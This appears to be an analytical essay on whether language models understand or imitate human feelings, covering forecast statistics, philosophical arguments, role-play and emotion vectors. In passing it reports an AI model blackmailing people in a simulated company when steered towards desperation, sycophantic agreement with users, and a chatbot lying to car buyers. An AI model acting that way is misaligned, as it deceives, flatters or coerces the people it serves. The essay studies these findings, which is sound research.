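Even accurate forecasts may reflect little more than the tone of the reply. Suppose the model's forecasts correlate at 0.60 with people's reported feelings across all replies, and raters who see only the replies score how positive each one sounds. If these ratings correlate at 0.80 with the forecasts and 0.65 with the feelings, they predict feelings slightly better than the model does.

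A partial correlation estimates how closely two things are related once a third is held constant. With F for the forecast, Y for the reported feeling and P for positivity, it is

r(F, Y given P) = (r_FY − r_FP × r_PY) / √[(1 − r_FP²)(1 − r_PY²)].

Here that gives

(0.60 − 0.80 × 0.65) / √[(1 − 0.64)(1 − 0.4225)] = 0.08 / 0.456 ≈ 0.18.

The forecast alone accounts for 36% of the variation in feelings, but for only about 3% of the variation that positivity doesn't explain. With 100 independent replies, the 95% confidence interval for the partial correlation would run from about −0.02 to 0.36, so the forecast's true contribution beyond positivity could be zero.

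Even 0.18 may be too high, because the positivity ratings contain error. Suppose their reliability is 0.87, meaning 87% of their variation reflects real differences in positivity. To correct for the error, we divide 0.80 × 0.65 by 0.87 and get about 0.60. That equals the forecast's correlation with feelings, so the forecast's own contribution disappears. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, showed that this kind of error often produces false findings, especially in large samples with moderately reliable measures. Averaging more raters' judgements of each reply would therefore help more than recruiting more poets.

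A low partial correlation doesn't prove that the model just copied the tone, either. Most people like positive replies, so a good forecast should take positivity into account. If the model had written the replies itself, it might have made them more positive because it predicted that a poet would take criticism badly. The forecast would then have affected the poet partly through the positivity of the reply. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* explains that the same correlations can fit whether a covariate is a confounder or a mediator.

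The surest solution is to hold positivity constant in the test. Researchers can pick replies that raters found equally positive and check whether the forecasts still identify the ones each poet liked. They can also keep a reply's wording fixed and change what the model is told about the poet, so tone can't explain any difference between the forecasts.

### Results that would support each explanation

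The four explanations of a gentle reply predict different results:

| Explanation | Forecasts | Choice of reply |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Add nothing to positivity and typical reactions | Equally gentle whoever the poet is |
| Recognition | Vary with the poet's present mood, but are the same for two equally nervous poets | Varies with present mood only |
| Forecast | Predict which reply suits which poet, even among equally positive replies | Doesn't change when the forecast changes |
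| Use | Predict which reply suits which poet, even among equally positive replies | Changes when the forecast changes, including through steering |

Some models would probably fall between these rows. One might forecast poorly but still base its replies on those forecasts. Another might choose good replies for each poet but forecast badly when asked, much as the reasoning model in the rock, paper, scissors experiment played well but predicted its partner's moves poorly. The second model could be relying on a very detailed set of habits or on a forecast it doesn't report, and only the experiments on its activations could show which.

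## Whether this is understanding or imitation

Suppose a model passed every test just described. It correctly predicted that a frank review would relieve one poet and crush another, and chose its replies accordingly, and steering the prediction changed its choice. Two researchers could accept all of this and still disagree about whether the model understood either poet.

The disagreement is partly about what "understanding" means. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) surveys the dispute over whether models understand language and the situations it describes. It contrasts mental models built on statistical correlations with ones built on causal mechanisms. For example, a system might have learned only that hurt replies tend to follow blunt reviews, or it might also represent why bluntness hurts. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) reports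 Mitchell and Krakauer's conclusion that the field needs to define different modes of understanding, and that a machine's may differ from a person's. In a 2022 poll that van Duijn and colleagues cite, about half of language researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### Words without the world

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known case against understanding in 2020. In outline:

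1. A language model learns from text alone, so it learns which words go with which.
2. To know what words mean, one must also connect them with something outside language.
3. Text alone doesn't supply that connection.

If this is right, a model could learn everything people write after a bereavement without knowing what bereavement is.

Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with a story about an octopus, which van Duijn and colleagues retell. Two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and begins to impersonate one of the islanders. It manages small talk, but when the other islander asks for help fending off a bear, it cannot help because it has never encountered anything the words refer to.

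If she had written that her brother had died, the octopus's imitation would probably have gone undetected. It would have seen condolences before, and "I'm so sorry" doesn't have to solve a practical problem, as advice about a bear does. So imitation is especially hard to detect in emotional conversation.

According to the best replies, meaning doesn't need such direct contact. Nobody perceives justice or a quark, and much of these words' meaning may lie in their relations to other concepts, which text reveals. The same is plausible for humiliation, which usually needs an audience, differs from guilt, and leads people to avoid situations where they expect it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) adds that a barometer can represent a coming storm even though a fall in air pressure, not the storm, causes the reading, and the same fall causes the storm. Grieving people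 write about grief, and their writing shapes the model, so there is at least a long causal chain from grief to the model's activations.

These replies make it hard to maintain that text teaches nothing about grief, but they don't show that it can teach what it is like to grieve. The first premise is also dated, because many current models process images and sound, and some act and observe the results, though van Duijn and colleagues note that this feedback reaches the model mostly as text.

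The octopus story implies that an imitator will fail in new situations. Accurate forecasts about poets in circumstances that nobody has written about would therefore be evidence against Bender and Koller's view, while forecasts that failed whenever the wording was unusual would support it. Other tasks provide some evidence of such failures. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13% when it was improbable. Later reasoning models do much better, but the probability of the answer still affects them. As evidence against Bender and Koller's view, van Duijn and colleagues describe text-only models that arrange colour words much as people perceive the colours.

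No result could settle the second premise, because it is a claim about what meaning is. The philosopher John Searle defended a version of it in 1980 with a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rule book. Searle concluded that fluent answers are never enough for understanding. Someone who holds this view can accept that the model's predictions about every poet are correct and still deny that it understands them.

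### Understanding as what a state does

On the opposite view, understanding how someone feels is nothing more than having internal states that carry information about that person's feelings, apply to new cases and guide behavior. A model with such states would therefore understand how that person feels.

Goldstein and Levinstein come close to this position, although they ask whether models have beliefs and desires, not whether they "understand". They first argue that language models meet five conditions for representation, taken from philosophical theories. An internal state should carry information about the thing it represents, affect behaviour, take part in something like ordinary reasoning, mirror the structure of that thing, and result from a process of selection, such as evolution or training.

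Their main example is a small network that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. It never saw the rules or a board, yet a probe could read the contents of each square from its activations with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers edited those activations to represent a different board, the network predicted moves that suited that board. It did equally well on games that started with an opening move left out of its training, so it hadn't just memorised games.

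The nearest equivalent for people concerns beliefs. In a 2024 study discussed by van Duijn and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues gave two small models false-belief stories and trained probes that could separately read what the character believed and what was true. Shifting the models' internal activations along the directions the probes had found changed the models' answers, even on tasks the probes weren't trained on. Another group found that representations of other people's beliefs shifted when the prompt changed in ways that shouldn't matter. Researchers have also found representations of the emotion in a message and of the tone of the coming reply, as with the emotion vectors in Claude, but not yet of how a reply will make someone feel. On the functional view, current models would therefore have some understanding of a poet's present mood, but whether they understand how a reply will make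 the poet feel remains open.

A sceptic can accept the evidence from vectors and steering and still doubt that it shows understanding. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) concedes that a model could learn the rich pattern of relations among fear, anger, joy and shame from human text without having emotions of its own. Steering doesn't refute this reading, since a concept can influence the output simply because the network uses it to predict text.

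Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world may be a good way to predict text. This seems right for other people's feelings. An activation pattern that exists because it helps predict words can still represent the poet's disappointment. The sceptical reading is a stronger objection to the idea that the model is disappointed on her behalf.

Goldstein and Levinstein are much less sure that models have beliefs and desires in the full sense, because these should produce stable behaviour and models can respond very differently to slightly different prompts. They consider two possible replies to this objection. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own aims, or a single aim, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the variation. The private-grader experiment makes the second reply less plausible, at least for factual questions, because the models agreed with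 users about as readily when no user would see the answer.

A gap between having the information and using it would count against the functional case. Van Duijn and colleagues describe models that correctly define an ABAB rhyme scheme and then fail to apply the definition, a failure the original researchers named Potemkin understanding. A model would have a similar problem if it predicted the poet's dismay, had every reason to avoid it and caused it anyway.

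Functionalists also disagree about how closely a mind has to resemble ours. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) compares two versions of functionalism. The version associated with the philosopher David Lewis counts a state as a belief or desire if it plays the role that common sense assigns to beliefs or desires, and software could have such states. Psychofunctionalists take the relevant roles from scientific psychology, and may deny that a system has beliefs or desires if it works very differently from a human. The same test results could therefore meet Lewis's definition but not the psychofunctionalists', and further experiments on the model wouldn't settle which definition to adopt.

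### The network and the character

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) suggests that the network and the character it plays are two separate things to ask about, whereas both views so far assume there is only one. Given a script in which a kind assistant talks to a user, a base model writes whatever such an assistant would probably say. We can describe this character as worried about the poet, just as we can describe Hamlet as grieving, without supposing that anything in the network worries.

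Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the person regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers, because no object was fixed at the start. Shanahan and colleagues think the character the chatbot plays is also partly undetermined and takes shape as the conversation goes on.

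A researcher could try this on the poem. After the model writes a gentle review that doesn't mention the last line, the researcher would ask what it really thought of that line and generate the answer twenty times. If the model called the line a cliché every time, the review might have concealed a settled opinion. If the answers ranged from "a cliché" to "the best thing in the poem", the model probably had no opinion to spare her from, and the review only sounded tactful.

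Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models, and they warn that further training may blur the line between the network and its characters. Marks and colleagues think that such training mainly refines one character, the Assistant, and they describe two extremes without deciding between them. The network might resemble an actor who has separate purposes and wears the Assistant as a mask, or an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no purposes apart from the character's.

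Chalmers gives the strongest reply to the role-play view in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, which argues that chatbots have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Berger and Dung (2026) explain in *Mask or Mind?* that a system has these if attributing beliefs and desires to it helps to explain what it does. For Chalmers, a model that always behaved as the character would *realise* the character, and "role-play" would add nothing to the explanation. It is unclear how persistent this behaviour would have to be.

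A chatbot's caring character may be least stable with the users who most need it. Lu and colleagues, whose work Berger and Dung discuss, found a direction in models' activations that corresponds to the Assistant character. The models stayed in this character when helping with coding and writing, but tended to drift away from it in emotional and philosophical conversations.

How deeply a model takes on a role also seems to depend on how it learned the role. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin, who would have accepted that an invisible "aether" carries light. They measured the models' internal representation of truth with a probe, scaled so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. When Llama 3.3 70B was only instructed to be the character, it answered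 every question about its identity in character, but its internal representation of truth hardly changed. Training it on 300 answers in character raised the score of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. A more thorough method raised the score by 0.12 by training the model on a written description of the character's outlook and then on accounts of itself as that character. When the researchers challenged these false claims, the model trained this way stood by them 62% of the time, compared with 14% after the lighter training.

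Developers give chatbots their personalities through extensive training, so the thorough method is probably the better comparison. Even with that method, a rise of 0.12 leaves the beliefs far from the average true statement. Sturgeon and colleagues add that the probe may track something other than belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. Berger and Dung cite work by Lampinen and colleagues in which a similar truth direction depended on the character the model was playing, so the question remains open. Preferences seem to change with the character more readily than beliefs do. Berger and Dung also cite a study in which a direction that tracked how much the Assistant liked a task was strongly active for mathematics and weakly active for writing a phishing email. When the model played an evil character, the direction was strongly active for phishing.

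A language model might predict a poet's reaction without caring about her. *Conversing with a Conversational Agent* (2026) warns against treating simulation as a single operation, and gives the familiar example of a weather model that simulates a storm without producing rain. Care may likewise be absent from even the best simulation of it. Prediction is more like addition, since a machine that simulates adding 2 and 3 and gets 5 has added them. If a network plays a friend who correctly foresees that the poet will be hurt, the network must have made that prediction, because nothing else could have. The exception is a friend whose lines are so conventional that they need no forecast.

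A researcher could test this by having the model play a loyal friend and then a bully, both writing to the same poet, and looking for activations that predict her reaction. If the same pattern predicted her hurt in both roles, and the friend avoided hurting her while the bully tried to, the prediction would come from the network, and the role would determine only how it was used. That would count against the claim that everything of interest belongs to the character. If the prediction itself changed with the role, so that the poet was always predicted to be easily hurt when the model played the bully, Shanahan and colleagues' view would be more plausible.

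Behaviour alone will rarely show whether a model understands or imitates, because a perfect imitation of an agent behaves as the agent would. Berger and Dung add that "role-play" is often too vague to predict anything, since a theorist can attribute an honest answer to an honest character and a lie to a dishonest one. They recommend checking whether behaviour responds more to what is at stake or to cues about the character. To test tact, researchers could make the consequences of hurting the poet more serious in one set of trials and change the description of the assistant in another. But a model playing a kind character would also respond to the stakes, so the comparison could make one explanation more likely without settling the question.

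*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) treats a character as something that emerges in a conversation and that the user helps to sustain, possibly with several models taking turns. It contrasts this with the philosopher Jonathan Birch's view that such characters are illusory. People can disagree about which view is right even if they agree on every word of the transcript and every model activation behind it.

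### Whether empathy requires feeling

A model could understand the poet in any of these senses and still not empathise with her, if empathy requires more than understanding. Critics of artificial empathy have named three further requirements.

One difference between understanding and imitation may be feeling. Carlos Montemayor, Jodi Halpern and Abrol Fairweather argue that empathic AI in health care faces obstacles in principle, because empathy there involves emotional engagement with the patient, which a machine lacks. A doctor who is moved by a patient's fear may notice what matters to the patient and ask about it, while a system that only classifies the fear has no feeling to prompt it to ask.

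In the psychologist Anat Perry's account, it also matters that the listener gives something up and chooses to do so. People have limited attention. A friend who sits up with you until three in the morning loses sleep and could have gone home, and knowing that is part of the comfort. A chatbot gives up nothing by responding, and it responds to everyone who writes to it, at any hour.

Michael Inzlicht and colleagues defend empathic AI by focusing on its effect on the recipient. People find empathy tiring and ration it, often in favour of those who resemble them. A machine doesn't tire, and if its words leave someone feeling heard, that is a real benefit regardless of how the words were produced. Someone awake and alone at three in the morning may realistically have nobody else to talk to.

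The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because the critics are mostly describing what the giver of empathy must be like, and the defenders what the recipient gets. A reply can comfort someone without being genuine empathy. But the critics also claim that comfort is worth less to the recipient when the giver gives up nothing to provide it, and researchers can test that.

Some of the evidence favours the critics. People feel less heard when they think an AI wrote the reply, and three weeks of feeling understood by a sycophantic chatbot didn't improve their general well-being. The label experiments don't separate the possible reasons for the first result, though. Readers may discount a machine's reply because it took no effort, because they assume there was no feeling behind it, or because they expect machines to be glib.

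A cleaner test would vary the effort while keeping the author human. Researchers would tell some readers that a volunteer had spent an hour on the reply, and others that the volunteer had pasted it from a file. If effort made no difference to how comforted people felt, either immediately or a month later, the empirical part of the argument that empathy's value depends on effort would fail. If it made a large difference, Inzlicht and colleagues would have to concede that users who know they are talking to an AI miss something important. Neither result would show whether comfort offered without feeling should be called "empathy".

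### Accurate forecasts without shared feeling

Whether we call it understanding or imitation, it is possible to predict a feeling without having it. The formula for third-person appraisal does not include the observer's own feelings. A woman who finds football dull can still predict how her brother will feel if his team loses a final.

Someone predicting how a fan will take a loss may reason from what she knows about fans, or imagine a loss of her own and adjust. Psychologists haven't settled which method people mainly use. Theory-theory holds that we apply a body of folk psychology, while simulation theory holds that we use our own minds as a model of the other person's. If simulation theory is correct, people use their own feelings to predict other people's, and someone without feelings would need another method. Such a method may exist. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that human writing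 is full of talk about what people think and want, and a language model can draw on all of it. The support system MultiESC made crude forecasts of people's relief, and hardly anyone would suppose that it felt relief itself. If every system without feelings kept failing on the hard cases, however much text and feedback it had, that would be a reason to think those cases require feeling.

A forecast also says nothing about what its owner wants. In this invented example, someone has correctly predicted how a poet will feel after each of three replies, from −5 (much worse) to +5 (much better):

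| Reply | Tonight | In a month |
|---|---|---|
| Frank list of faults | −2 | +3 |
| Lavish praise | +4 | −3 |
| Mockery | −5 | −4 |

A friend who cares how the poet's work turns out sends the list, a company that wants her to open its app again tomorrow sends the praise, and a bully sends the mockery. All three rely on the same numbers, and each would do worse if those numbers were less accurate.

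Shanahan and colleagues give a commercial version, in which a chatbot is instructed to sell a car for more than it is worth. One buyer knows the mileage but not the age, and another knows the age but not the mileage. To cheat them both, the chatbot has to lie to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage, so it must keep track of what each buyer knows. A considerate seller would use the same knowledge to tell each buyer the missing fact.

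Affective empathy helps restrain people from hurting others, because someone who shares another's pain has a motive not to cause it. This restraint is unreliable, and it is weaker towards strangers and outsiders. A system without affective empathy would need some other reason to use its predictions of emotional impact well, and making those predictions more accurate wouldn't provide that reason.

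### What emotions do, and what the vectors show

Whether a model has anything like affective empathy depends partly on whether it has anything like emotions. Goldenberg and Gross assess the emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by asking what emotions are for. They identify two functions of emotions, which are to shape how we interpret a situation and to reorganise how we respond to it.

Goldenberg and Gross find partial support for the first. The model evaluates the context and produces representations that track its emotional significance, somewhat as appraisal does in people. But the same event can frighten one person and excite another, and reviews of brain imaging have not found a consistent pattern of activity for each emotion. Because Claude's vectors are consistent, Goldenberg and Gross regard them as learned concepts of emotions rather than emotions.

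That last inference looks weak, because the consistency could come from the method. Each vector is an average over many stories, so the method yields one direction per emotion however much the individual cases vary. A better comparison would measure how much the activations differ from one frightening situation to the next.

Goldenberg and Gross see the larger shortfall in the second function. When a person becomes afraid, attention narrows to the threat, decisions speed up, the body prepares to act, and memory favours what was frightening. These changes last through the episode and then fade. They consider such changes part of the fear, not consequences of it. Claude's vectors strongly affect what it writes. In a simulated company, steering towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised the model's rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%, and steering the other way reduced it to zero. Goldenberg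 and Gross accept such results but say that the vectors influence the text as any other feature of the context would, while the computation behind each word keeps the same fixed structure.

A transformer's structure is fixed, but how much weight it gives to each earlier word depends on its current activations, so a fear vector could in principle narrow its attention. To test this, researchers could add the "afraid" vector partway through a long conversation and check whether the model then gave more weight to threatening passages, whether it reasoned more briefly before deciding, and whether these changes outlasted the steering. Goldenberg and Gross ask for evidence of this general kind. Large and lasting changes would make the case against functional emotions much weaker. If the vector changed only the model's choice of words, Goldenberg and Gross's description of it as a concept would stand.

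They don't require a body or conscious feeling. Their example of a non-biological emotion is collective fear, in which a threatened group concentrates on the danger and makes decisions faster, although the state belongs to no single member. By that standard, a language model whose processing reorganised itself in response to a user's distress would have a functional counterpart of affective empathy. It might still feel nothing, just as a frightened crowd can meet the standard without any experience beyond that of its members.
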